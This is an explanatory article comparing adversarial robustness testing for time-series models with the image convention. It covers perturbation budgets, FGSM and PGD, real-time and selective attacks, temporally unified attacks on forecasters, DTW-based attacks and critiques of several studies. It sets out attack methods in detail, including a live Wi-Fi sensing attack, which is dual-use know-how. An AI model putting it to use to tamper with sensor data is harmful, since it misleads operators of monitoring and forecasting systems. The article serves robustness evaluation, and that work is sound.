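# Adversarial robustness for time series: how it differs from robustness for images

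## What an adversarial test is, for an image and for a time series

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration can change a few pixel values in a photograph or a few readings in a heart trace. A model is adversarially robust if such alterations rarely cause it to make errors. A tester measures this by running an attack (a program that searches for harmful alterations within a stated limit) on inputs with known answers and counting how many the model still gets right.

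Adversarial examples predate deep learning. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers showed in 2004 that the linear spam filters of the time had adversarial examples, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make them for neural networks. Most of the work since then has dealt with images. NIST lists the most common data types in the literature as images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables. The list has no separate entry for time series, although a sound recording is one. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) still describes attacks on time series as an emerging area.

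### The limit on the change

Let x be the input, y its correct answer and δ the change that the attacker adds, called the perturbation. The attack succeeds if δ belongs to a set of changes that the tester allowed beforehand and the model's answer to x + δ is no longer y. Without that set, the test would be meaningless, because the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

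Testers usually define the set by size, and they measure size with one of the Lp norms. For the perturbation δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) the common ones come out as follows:

- L∞, the largest single change, is 0.1.
- L2, the root of the summed squares, is √0.03, or about 0.17.
- L0, the number of values changed, is 3.

The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that the test allows in the chosen norm.

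*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the standard public leaderboard for image classifiers, scores a model by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly is generally intractable, so testers run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because an attack may fail from a poor step size or too few steps, and a better attack can lower the score. A certificate, which is a proof that no allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify an input, provides a lower bound.

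### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume it because they want the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the model and see its outputs. NIST also describes grey-box attacks between these two, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

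An attacker without access to the model's internals can also train a substitute, attack that with full knowledge, and try the result on the real target. This works because perturbations transfer, meaning that a change that fools one model often fools another. How much weaker the attack becomes depends on the substitute. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. A seven-step attack using the network's own gradients lowered accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack lowered it only to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when computed on a copy with ordinary training. These are old results for one network, but they show why high accuracy under a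 black-box attack is poor evidence of high accuracy under a white-box one.

These attacks happen after training, when the attacker alters the input to a finished model. NIST calls this evasion. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training data so that the finished model misbehaves. A backdoor attack needs access at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern in the model's input. With time series, the same alteration can be both evasion and poisoning. If the owner of a forecasting model retrains it every month on the readings it has received, an altered reading is evasion when the model uses it to make a forecast and poisoning when the model is later trained on it. "Adversarial robustness" without a qualifier means robustness to evasion.

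### The image convention

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software divides by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. This range is the same for every picture from every camera, so a given budget means the same thing for all of them. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. RobustBench also uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for the same images, and an L∞ budget of 4/255 for the larger photographs in ImageNet. The fixed range also limits how large a budget can sensibly be because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

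The convention is still widely used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, 98 of them in the track for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust of those classifies 93.6% of images correctly when they are clean and 75.28% under attack.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies very small budgets by the precision of the image. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a good classifier's output should not change in response to anything smaller. This argument does not cover a budget of 8/255, which is eight times as large and has to be justified by human perception instead. Croce and colleagues take thresholds from the literature that are supposed to leave the true label unchanged. In practice, this means that a person looking at the altered picture would still call it a horse,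 although nobody checks this for each picture.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked whether altered images still fit their labels. They took the 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 images (out of 10,000) that fooled their best model and had three people and GPT-4 classify them. By their criterion, 727 no longer fitted their label. Some showed nothing recognisable, and others clearly showed the wrong thing. They estimate that people would score about 90% on the full attacked set. The three people were all members of the research team, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but some attacks clearly do change what an image shows. The other half of the convention, that nothing looks different, is also doubtful. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports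 that even simple detection programs catch the leaderboard's 8/255 attacks almost perfectly, so a change that a person misses can still be obvious to software.

The image convention is an approximation even for images. It works because pixel values have a fixed range and people are very good at recognizing what a picture shows.

### What a model reads when it reads a time series

A time series is a list of values, x₁ to x_T, in the order they were recorded. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, 2020) gives electrocardiograms, blood sugar, share prices and industrial sensor readings as examples. A series with one variable is univariate. A wristband that records acceleration in three directions produces a multivariate series with three channels, so each timestamp has three values.

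A time-series model usually reads a window of consecutive timestamps rather than the whole series, and the window then moves forward. Successive inputs can therefore overlap, unlike those of an image classifier. For example, if a forecaster reads the last 96 hourly values and runs every hour, each window shares 95 values with the one before, and each reading appears in 96 windows.

Practitioners often rescale a time series before giving it to a model. The most common method is z-normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the series and divides by its standard deviation, so that the result has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a room's temperature has mean 20 °C and standard deviation 5 °C, a reading of 22 °C becomes 0.4. An L∞ budget of 0.1 on the rescaled data lets each reading change by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, which is 0.5 °C in that room but 0.02 °C in a laboratory fridge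 whose temperature has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C.

Three tasks account for most of the work on robustness, and a wrong answer looks different in each:

- In classification the model assigns a label to a series, for instance the activity of the person wearing a sensor. An attack succeeds if the label changes, just as with images.
- In forecasting the model predicts the next values. It has no label to flip, so the attacker tries to make the forecast error large or to push the forecast in a chosen direction.
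- In anomaly detection the model gives each timestamp or window a score and raises an alarm above a threshold. The attacker wants to hide a real fault below the threshold or to set off false alarms.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss L, which measures the model's error. The standard attacks keep the parameters fixed and change the input to increase L, following the gradient ∇ₓL. For each input value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how steeply the loss rises.

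The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every value by the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the best possible move under an L∞ budget if the loss rises or falls in a straight line. For a deep network it only roughly does, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

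xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Π stands for projection, which moves a point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ budget, this means clipping every value to within ε of its original value in x. PGD starts at a random point in the allowed set. The basic iterative method (BIM) is the same procedure started from x.

The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested their hardened CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale, and measured 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overrated the network by about ten points.

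Neither formula is specific to pixels, so Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) could apply FGSM and BIM unchanged in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, the first large study of time-series classifiers. They also took ε = 0.1 from image papers. Image attacks commonly clip a second time to keep every pixel within the valid range, and *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes this as an option in a widely used attack library. The BIM procedure that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues print for series omits this second step and clips only to the budget. A z-normalised series has no obvious range to clip to.

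### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose a model classifies three consecutive readings from a machine, x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), by computing their weighted sum with weights w = (1, −2, 1). A positive score means "fault" and a negative one "normal". Here the score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.3, so the model outputs "fault". The score is positive when the middle reading is below the average of its neighbours, so the model in effect detects a dip.

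The attacker wants a negative score and has an L∞ budget of 0.1. The loss for the correct answer, "fault", grows as the score falls, so its gradient has signs (−, +, −), opposite to those of the weights. FGSM therefore subtracts 0.1 from the first and third readings and adds 0.1 to the second. The new readings are (0.4, 0.4, 0.3) and the new score is 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.1. The score has fallen by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.4, and its sign has flipped. Any budget above 0.075 would have been enough to flip it. FGSM is exact for a linear score, so no other perturbation within the budget lowers the score further.

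Random noise of the same size is much weaker. Only one of the eight ways to add or subtract 0.1 across three readings flips the score's sign. The gap widens as the series gets longer, and Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument for images. With 500 readings and weights of size 1, the worst perturbation of 0.1 per reading moves the score by 50, while random signs typically move it by about 2.

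The choice of norm matters as much as the size of the budget. Under an L2 budget of 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × √6, or about 0.24, so the machine still counts as faulty. Under an L0 budget of one value, with no limit on the size of the change, the attacker can raise the middle reading by a little over 0.15, and the machine no longer counts as faulty.

Whether the attack in this example succeeded depends on what the label "fault" means, because the altered readings no longer contain a dip. If "fault" describes the machine, the attack worked, since the machine is still broken. If it means only that the readings contain a dip, the model's new answer is correct and the attacker has just produced a different series. This question rarely arises for a photograph of a horse when the perturbation budget is small.

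### Where the image assumptions fail

A tester who carries the image procedure over to a series runs into four assumptions that no longer hold, in roughly this order:

1. *Inputs are independent.* The tester first has to decide which values the attacker can change, and when. Image attacks perturb each picture separately. If an attack on overlapping windows does the same, it can raise the two o'clock reading in one window and lower it in the next, and no single recording contains both. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes this objection to existing attacks on forecasters.
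2. *The range is fixed.* When the tester sets ε, a series offers no common scale from 0 to 255. Sensors have limits, but each kind has its own, and a share price has no upper limit at all.
3. *The label is obvious.* *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning*, a set of slides from Washington State University, gives smallest normalised L2 distances between series of different classes in WISDM, a collection of activity recordings. They run from 0.015 down to 0.003. A perturbation that looks tiny can thus carry a series into another class, which is one reason why some researchers prefer dynamic time warping, a comparison that first aligns the two series in time.
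4. *A person judges whether anything changed.* Often nobody looks at the series, and someone who did might not know what a normal one looks like. Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, list other things that a perturbation has to respect: the continuity of the signal, the bounds of the sensor and the correlations between sensors. A program can check all of these, including on series that look fine to a person.

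## Deciding which values an attacker can change, and when

Someone attacking an image can examine every pixel, take time to compute a perturbation, and change any pixel they like. A time series often reaches the model while the sensor is still recording it, so the attacker can't change past values or see future ones. For example, an attacker who controls a thermometer at 14:00 can change the 14:00 reading and later ones, but not the 13:00 reading, which is already in the database. They also have to choose the change to the 14:00 reading without knowing what the 15:00 reading will be.

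How far these limits apply depends on where the attacker has access. Someone who has broken into the database can rewrite the 13:00 reading. Someone who intercepts data between the database and the model can alter each window separately. Someone who supplies a finished archive for later use with a model can treat it like an image. The limits apply fully only to an attacker who alters values as they are recorded. Researchers who call an attack "real-time" or "practical" usually have this attacker in mind, but their methods sometimes do things this attacker could not.

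### Acting before the rest has arrived

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the two limits as one formula. Let x₁ to xₙ be the series and r_t the change to the value at time t. Then

r_t = g(x₁, …, x_{t−d−1}) if t > d + 1, and r_t = 0 otherwise.

Here g is the program that computes the change, and d is the delay, the number of timestamps it takes to compute and emit that change. With a delay of two, the change to the tenth value can depend only on the first seven values, and the first three values stay unchanged. PGD breaks this rule because its gradient at each value generally depends on the whole series.

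The formula implies that an attacker who waits sees more of the series but can change less of it, and by the end can change nothing. The attacker could instead prepare a single fixed perturbation that works tolerably on most inputs, but this ignores whatever they observe during the attack. Gong and colleagues wanted to use those observations. They attacked a recogniser of ten spoken commands, of which only "stop" begins with "st", so the first sounds can be enough to predict the rest.

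Training g by trial and error is hard because the attacker learns whether the attack worked only at the end of a clip. Gong and colleagues therefore ran a slow, ordinary attack on complete clips and trained a neural network to imitate it from the part of each clip heard so far. The attack could add five bursts of noise, each 0.01 seconds long, to a one-second clip. Every 0.01 seconds, the network updated its estimate of the five best moments for a burst, and the program emitted one when any of those moments arrived.

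At the loudest setting, the ordinary attack changed the recogniser's answer in 90.5% of clips and the real-time imitation in 43.5%. The error analysis suggests that this gap is due more to poor imitation than to not knowing the future. The real-time bursts missed the ordinary attack's timing by 0.114 seconds on average, and the network's estimates were still off by 0.109 seconds when it had the whole clip, so most of the timing error came from poor imitation. The ordinary attack was hard to imitate because its random search gave different results on different runs. The experiment left out the weakening and distortion of sound in a room, and the noise was audible.

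Later work on live speech also predicted the perturbation. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) forecasts which noise will be most effective by the time it plays. Under real-time constraints, this method disrupted the speech recogniser DeepSpeech 3.9 times as much as the baselines, measured by wrong words. *VSMask* (2023) uses real-time prediction to protect speakers from voice cloning, on the grounds that PGD is impractical for streaming speech.

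### Choosing the moment

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may prefer to act rarely, and then has to choose when. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who sees n items one at a time and can attack only k of them. The attacker has to make a final decision on each item as it arrives.

This is a version of the secretary problem, a classic puzzle about an employer who interviews candidates one by one and must accept or reject each on the spot. The value of an item is the loss that the model would suffer if the attacker altered it. Mladenovic and colleagues' algorithm, VIRTUAL+, works as follows:

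1. It lets the first part of the stream pass and keeps a list of the k highest values.
2. After that, it attacks any item whose value is at least the lowest on the list, and puts the new value on the list in place of that lowest one.
3. It stops after k attacks.

For k = 2 and a long stream in random order, the expected total value is at least 42.7% of what an attacker with perfect hindsight would collect. In practice, the attacker doesn't know the target model and has to estimate the values with a substitute model.

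The experiments used images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with 1,000 attacks allowed, FGSM perturbations made on a substitute model fooled the target 59.2% of the time when the attacker picked images at random, 85.2% when VIRTUAL+ picked them, and 86.5% when they were picked with hindsight. The effect was larger on classifiers hardened by adversarial training, where the rate rose from 32.5% on random images to 91.7% on images the algorithm chose. An average over all test inputs can therefore badly understate a selective attacker's success rate, and that should hold for time series too.

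The guarantee is harder to carry over to time series because it assumes a random order, which the experiments produced by shuffling the images. Windows of a time series come in a fixed order and resemble their neighbours, so the best opportunities may all fall in one stormy week that the attacker could not have predicted from the first part of the stream. In the image experiments, the attacker also saw each image whole and could alter it without affecting the next. When windows overlap, altering a reading in one also alters the later windows that contain it.

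*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tests selective attacks on real minute-by-minute data on household electricity use. The forecaster predicts the next value and an interval that should contain it. The attacker knows the model and perturbs the input only when this interval is among the widest tenth of recent ones. The paper reports errors up to 2.42 times as large as those from a non-selective attack that perturbs a similar share of steps.

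There are good reasons to doubt the factor of 2.42. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, but it normally means the opposite, so their rule picks the steps where the model is least certain. Many of these are demand peaks, where a forecaster would probably make larger errors even without an attack. The score counts only the attacked steps, and they don't compare it with the error on those same steps without an attack, so some of the increase may come from choosing hard moments. They also don't specify whether an altered reading stays altered in later windows, or what the attacker uses in place of the still unknown next value when computing the gradient.

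### One reading in 96 windows

When a window of 96 values moves forward one step at a time, an attack that treats each window as a separate image computes 96 changes to the same reading. FGSM changes the reading by the full budget each time, raising it in some windows and lowering it in others. PGD can give it a different value in each of the 96 windows.

Su, Bao and Zhang, in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, ruled this out by definition. Let v_t be the reading at time t and δ_{n,l} the change to the l-th value in window n. A perturbation is temporally unified if

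δ_{n,l} = p_t whenever the l-th value of window n is v_t, with |p_t| ≤ ε · |v_t|.

The attacker chooses one series of changes p, and each window receives the part of p that covers its timestamps. This removes most of the attacker's freedom. A window-by-window attack can set 96,000 values separately across a thousand successive windows, but those windows cover only 1,095 different timestamps.

Finding a good p is harder than attacking one window, because each change affects many forecasts at once. The method of Su and colleagues repeats three steps:

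1. Add the current changes to all windows, run the model on each, and compute the gradient of its loss.
2. For each timestamp, add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it: g_t = Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂v_t, where Lᵢ is the loss on window i.
3. Combine g_t with a running total of earlier gradients (the momentum, which steadies the direction), move p_t by a small step in the direction of the sign, and clip it to the budget.

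Suppose a reading appears in three windows, with gradients of −3, +1 and +1. Separate attacks would lower the reading in the first window and raise it in the other two. The gradients sum to −1, so the unified attack lowers the reading in all three. This raises the loss in the first window by more than it lowers the loss in the other two. Like PGD, the method needs one gradient computation per window in each round. A simpler version that handles each timestamp separately would need about 96.

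Su and colleagues tested this on three data sets, which cover electricity transformers (ETTh1), electricity consumption and road traffic. They used four forecasters with different architectures: FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer. The models read 96 values and predicted the next 96. The attacker could change each value by up to 10%, in ten steps of 1%. The table shows how much the mean squared error rose, averaged over the models. In the transfer columns, the attacker computed the perturbation on one of the other models.

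| Data set | White-box, unified method | White-box, best baseline | Transfer, unified method | Transfer, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 10.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Electricity | 25.7% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Traffic | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

One model, iTransformer, accounts for much of the 25.7%. Its error on the electricity data rose by 55.6%, while the other three models' errors rose by between 14.8% and 24.2%.

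### Whether the comparison is fair

The eight baselines, including FGSM, BIM and PGD, attack each window separately, so they don't produce a unified perturbation. To get one, Su and colleagues randomly picked one of the conflicting values for each timestamp. In the example with gradients −3, +1 and +1, this picks the wrong direction two times out of three. Each window then receives a mix of changes, most of which the attack computed for other windows.

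In a further experiment on TimesNet and the traffic data, each window could first have its own perturbation. FGSM then raised the error by 85.9%, and the strongest baseline, ADJM, an attack designed to push forecasts up or down, raised it by 105.3%. After the random pick, the increases fell to 3.8% for FGSM and 1.2% for ADJM. The unified method raised the error by 15.5%.

The comparison is a fair test of whether an image attack works when it is run window by window and only one value is kept per reading. It doesn't, at least when that value is picked at random. The comparison is much less fair as a ranking of attack algorithms, since only one of the attacks optimised the quantity being scored. A fairer baseline would sum the FGSM gradients over the windows before taking the sign. The unified method does nearly this when it takes a single step, and in a test with SegRNN on ETTh1, a single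 step came close to the method's full strength. Most of the advantage in that test therefore seems to come from summing the gradients, with little from the momentum or the repeated steps.

PGD was probably also handicapped by its step size. It is normally stronger than FGSM, but it raised TimesNet's error by only 59.6% in the window-by-window test. After PGD's random start, ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, can't carry a value that begins on the wrong side all the way to the opposite limit. BIM, which has no random start, scored exactly the same as FGSM.

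The drop from about 86–105% to 15.5% is probably the most useful result here. It comes from one model and one data set, and a better unified attack might narrow the gap. Still, a tester who attacks windows separately and reports a doubled error may be describing an effect no tampered sensor could cause.

### Consistent values that depend on the future

Su and colleagues justify their constraint by noting that no one can change a reading once the system has observed it. Their perturbations respect this in that each reading has only one altered value. But an attacker at the sensor has to choose that value when the reading arrives, and the method can't compute it by then.

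In an hourly series, the last window that contains the 14:00 reading begins at 14:00 and runs for 96 hours, and the model then forecasts the next 96 hours. To compute the loss for this window, the attacker needs the true values up to 191 hours after 14:00, which is almost eight days. Repeating the steps requires even later data, because the change at 14:00 then depends on the changes to neighbouring readings, which depend on later data still. After ten rounds the dependence can reach 1,046 hours, or more than six weeks. The method adds up the gradients of 96 windows, but only the window that ends at 14:00 is complete when the attacker has to act.

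The results therefore apply to an attacker with hindsight, such as someone who doctors an archive before others run a model over it. This is a legitimate worst case, as white-box access is, but it doesn't support the claim that the attack is practical for tampering with live data. Testing that claim would require running a version that fills in the missing values with forecasts and measuring how much of the 10.9%, 25.7% and 9.5% remains. Su and colleagues report no such experiment.

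Other recent work has the same gap. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) also allows one change per timestamp, shared by all windows. So does a small demonstration on a classifier at CERN in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026). Anand and Pappas choose the whole sequence of changes to maximise the error against the true later values. They explicitly aim to defend against the worst case, and they give the attacker full knowledge of the model, the alarm system and the data.

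*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) lists the missing future values as one of two main obstacles to using existing attacks on traffic forecasts. An attacker can substitute the model's own clean forecast for the true values and try to move the new forecast away from it. But the two forecasts are identical before the attack starts, so their squared difference is at its minimum and has zero gradient, which leaves FGSM with no direction to follow. A random start, as in PGD, avoids this problem.

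### An attack that obeys both limits

If an attacker sets each value once, as it is recorded, every window that covers that moment automatically contains the same value. An attack can also be consistent across windows without setting each value at recording time. In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack*, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) built an attack that sets values as they are recorded and ran it over real radio links.

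The target is a classifier that recognises what people in a room are doing from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. The attacker is the router, and the attack is meant to protect their privacy. Each Wi-Fi packet starts with a known signal from which the receiving device measures the radio channel, and these measurements form the time series that the classifier reads. The router slightly alters the known signal, so the device records a false measurement. It computes each alteration from the five latest measurements, which cover about a tenth of a second. The attack requires no knowledge of the classifier, its sampling rate, or where its windows begin and end.

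Like Gong and colleagues, Kim and colleagues trained a network to imitate an attack that uses complete recordings, in this case a gradient attack on a substitute classifier. They also trained a second network to distinguish the imitations from the originals, and trained the first to fool it. This helped when conditions changed. In one test, they trained the attack where walls blocked the direct path between the antennas and used it where the path was clear. Without the second network, the attack needed a perturbation 6 decibels stronger to reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance.

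Kim and colleagues compared this real-time attack, which doesn't know future values, with attacks that use the complete recording and change the classifier's input directly. When the target had the same architecture as the substitute, the real-time attack needed a perturbation at most 1.6 decibels stronger to halve the classifier's accuracy, and at most 1.9 decibels stronger to cut it by 80%. Against some other classifiers, the real-time attack worked better. It spreads its changes evenly, whereas attacks that use the whole recording tend to concentrate on a few critical moments and lose their effect if the classifier's window doesn't include those moments.

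In the live test, computing a perturbation took 0.6 milliseconds, and a new measurement arrived every 20 milliseconds. The attack more than halved the classifier's accuracy while 99.7% of data packets still got through. However, the perturbation was only 4 decibels weaker than the signal, making it much larger than the tiny changes used in image tests.

It isn't clear why having to work in real time weakened this attack so little and the voice-command attack so much. This may be partly because the router can alter every measurement, whereas the voice attack had five short bursts to place and wasted any that came at the wrong moment. Since the effect differed so much between these two cases, a tester has to measure it for the system in question by running the same attack with and without access to later values.

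### Questions for the threat model

For an image, a norm, a budget and a level of access to the model describe most attackers well enough. For a series, the tester also has to settle the following:

1. *Where does the attacker make the change?* At the sensor, each reading gets one altered value. In the database, the attacker may be able to revise it later. At the model's input, each window can differ, but the owner can catch this by checking whether the readings that two windows share are identical.
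2. *When does each value become final, and how long does the attacker need?* A delay of one timestamp is harmless if the series changes slowly and may ruin the attack if it doesn't.
3. *What does the attacker know at that moment?* This includes any true future value in the loss. If the attack uses one, the result is a worst case with hindsight, and the tester should label it that way.
4. *Does the attacker know how the model cuts the series into windows?* Many attacks assume so without mentioning it.
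5. *Which timestamps can the attacker reach, and how many?* Someone who gained access an hour ago can alter only the last part of the current window, and someone who fears detection may alter one reading in ten.
6. *Which outputs count towards the score?* An altered reading can affect 96 forecasts. Scoring only the attacked steps hides the effect on the others, and if the attacker chose those steps, the score means little without the clean error on the same steps.

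## Choosing a measure of small change

After deciding which readings an attacker can alter, a tester must limit how far the attacker can alter them. Most attacks on time series use an Lp norm, a measure taken from image tests. Critics have proposed three replacements: dynamic time warping (DTW), which compares two series after aligning them in time; limits on summary statistics such as the mean; and limits on the frequencies that the perturbation may contain. The choice matters because one change can be smaller than another under one measure but larger under a different one.

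### The complaints about Lp norms

An Lp norm compares each altered reading with the original reading at the same timestamp. If a heartbeat arrives a moment late, most of the readings around it change, so the norm is large even though the curve has the same shape. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019), which attacks a classifier of electrocardiograms, cites two studies in which people ranked curves by similarity. Dynamic time warping (DTW) came closer to those rankings than Euclidean distance (the L2 norm of the difference).

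Conversely, a perturbation with a small norm can change a series's true class, as in the WISDM activity recordings discussed earlier. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) reports that some series from different classes in a data set of chlorine concentrations were at most 0.3 apart in L2. FGSM with ε = 0.3 produced perturbations of about that size. In HAPT, a collection of activity recordings, an optimisation attack borrowed from image work changed some series by 1.5 or more in L∞, which is more than the distance between many pairs of series with different labels.

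If two series with different labels are within the attack budget of each other, an attacker can turn one into the other, so no classifier can get both right under attack. This is a good reason to reject the budget but a weaker reason to reject the norm, since a smaller budget in the same norm would also fix the problem.

### How DTW compares two series

To compare x and z, both with T values, DTW fills in a T × T grid. Cell (i, j) holds the lowest cost of aligning the first i values of x with the first j values of z:

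C(i, j) = d(xᵢ, zⱼ) + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}

Here d is the difference between two values, for instance the absolute difference. The grid starts with C(1, 1) = d(x₁, z₁), and cells outside it are treated as infinite. The result is DTW(x, z) = C(T, T). The three options in the minimum are to match the same value of z with the next value of x, to match the same value of x with the next value of z, or to move to the next value in both.

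The route through the grid is called the alignment path. It never goes backwards, and it always matches the first value of one series with the first value of the other, and the last with the last. The diagonal path matches each value with the one at the same timestamp, as an Lp norm does.

Take x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and move the peak one step later, so that z = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The rows of the grid follow x and the columns follow z:

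| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 0 | z₃ = 0 | z₄ = 1 | z₅ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₅ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom right cell is 0, so DTW measures no difference between the two series. The path with the smallest total distance matches the second zero of x with two zeros of z, then the peak of x with the peak of z, and then the last two zeros of x with the last zero of z.

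Now leave the peak where it was and add 0.1 to every value. Every cell on any path then costs at least 0.1, and a path needs at least five cells, so DTW is 0.5. The common measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Peak one step later | 0.1 added everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 0.1 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| L0 | 2 | 5 |
| DTW | 0 | 0.5 |

The shift is the larger change under L∞ and L2 but the smaller one under DTW. It is also smaller under L0, but only because the peak is one reading wide. Shifting a broad wave changes almost every value.

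Neither ranking is right in general. If the model z-normalises its input, normalisation removes the added 0.1. If the peak marks the moment a valve opened, the shift in time may be the only change that matters.

If no reading changes by more than ε, the differences along the diagonal path add up to at most T × ε, so an L∞ limit of ε also keeps DTW at or below T × ε. A limit on DTW does not limit L∞, however, because shifting a peak of height 1,000 in time can change individual readings by 1,000 and leave DTW at zero.

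### An attack that fixes the alignment first

DTW is awkward to use inside a gradient attack. The minimum in the recursion has no gradient at points where the best path switches, and the best path can change after every step. A smoothed version called Soft-DTW has a gradient, but computing it still requires filling the whole grid at every step. Chen and colleagues measured 12.28 seconds of processor time per step with Soft-DTW and 0.05 seconds with L2. They dropped DTW and measured the smoothness of the perturbation instead.

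Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, avoid the search over alignments altogether. Their attack picks one alignment path P at random at the start and keeps it. The cost along that path is

dist_P(x, z) = Σ d(xᵢ, zⱼ), summed over the cells (i, j) of P.

DTW is the smallest total distance along any alignment path, so it cannot exceed dist_P, the distance along a particular path P. If the attack keeps dist_P below a bound δ, DTW is below δ as well. Using dist_P in place of DTW also means that the computation per step grows with the series length T instead of T².

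In the example above, suppose P matches the old peak with the later one. The series with the smallest distance from the original along P is then (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), so the attack moves towards a one-step shift and adjusts the values from there. Another random path would distort time differently. Belkhouja and colleagues exclude paths near the corners of the grid because these paths match a few readings with a very long stretch and produce series that no longer resemble the original.

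The attack then runs up to 5,000 steps of gradient descent on

L = L_label + α₁ · dist_P(x, z) − α₂ · dist_diag(x, z).

L_label falls until the model scores the attacker's chosen class above every other class by a set margin, and then stays flat. The last term rewards a larger distance along the diagonal path, which steers the attack towards examples that an L2 attack would miss. Both weights are 0.5.

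Belkhouja and colleagues also state a theorem that P ends up as the path with the smallest total difference, so that dist_P equals DTW. This isn't always true. It fails, for example, when x = (0, 1), differences are squared, and P matches z₁ with both readings of x. The z that minimizes the total along P is then (0.5, 1), which gives 0.5 along P but only 0.25 along the diagonal. The attack doesn't depend on the theorem, since an upper bound on DTW is enough. On one ECG data set, the path with the smallest total did converge to P.

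### What the DTW results show

The main tests used five multivariate data sets: AtrialFibrillation, Epilepsy, ERing, Heartbeat and RacketSports. With full knowledge of a convolutional network, the attack moved every series into the chosen class. Perturbations computed without access to the attacked model also worked on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with success rates from 65% on Heartbeat to 98% on ERing. Adversarial training with PGD examples lowered these rates only to between 55% and 93%. The AtrialFibrillation result means little because the ordinary LSTM correctly classified only 26% of the unaltered series in that data set.

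A success rate of 100% isn't comparable with a robust accuracy at a fixed ε. The published algorithm is designed to keep the distance small, but it never rejects an example for exceeding δ, and the paper gives no δ alongside its success rates. The loss doesn't impose a limit indirectly either, because if the path matches an altered value with only one original value, moving that value far away raises both distance terms by similar amounts, and with equal weights the increases largely cancel. The PGD and FGSM baselines, by contrast, had a fixed ε below 1.

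The results for PGD-trained models show that training on changes at fixed timestamps leaves a model vulnerable to changes in timing, but they don't establish that DTW is the better measure of similarity.

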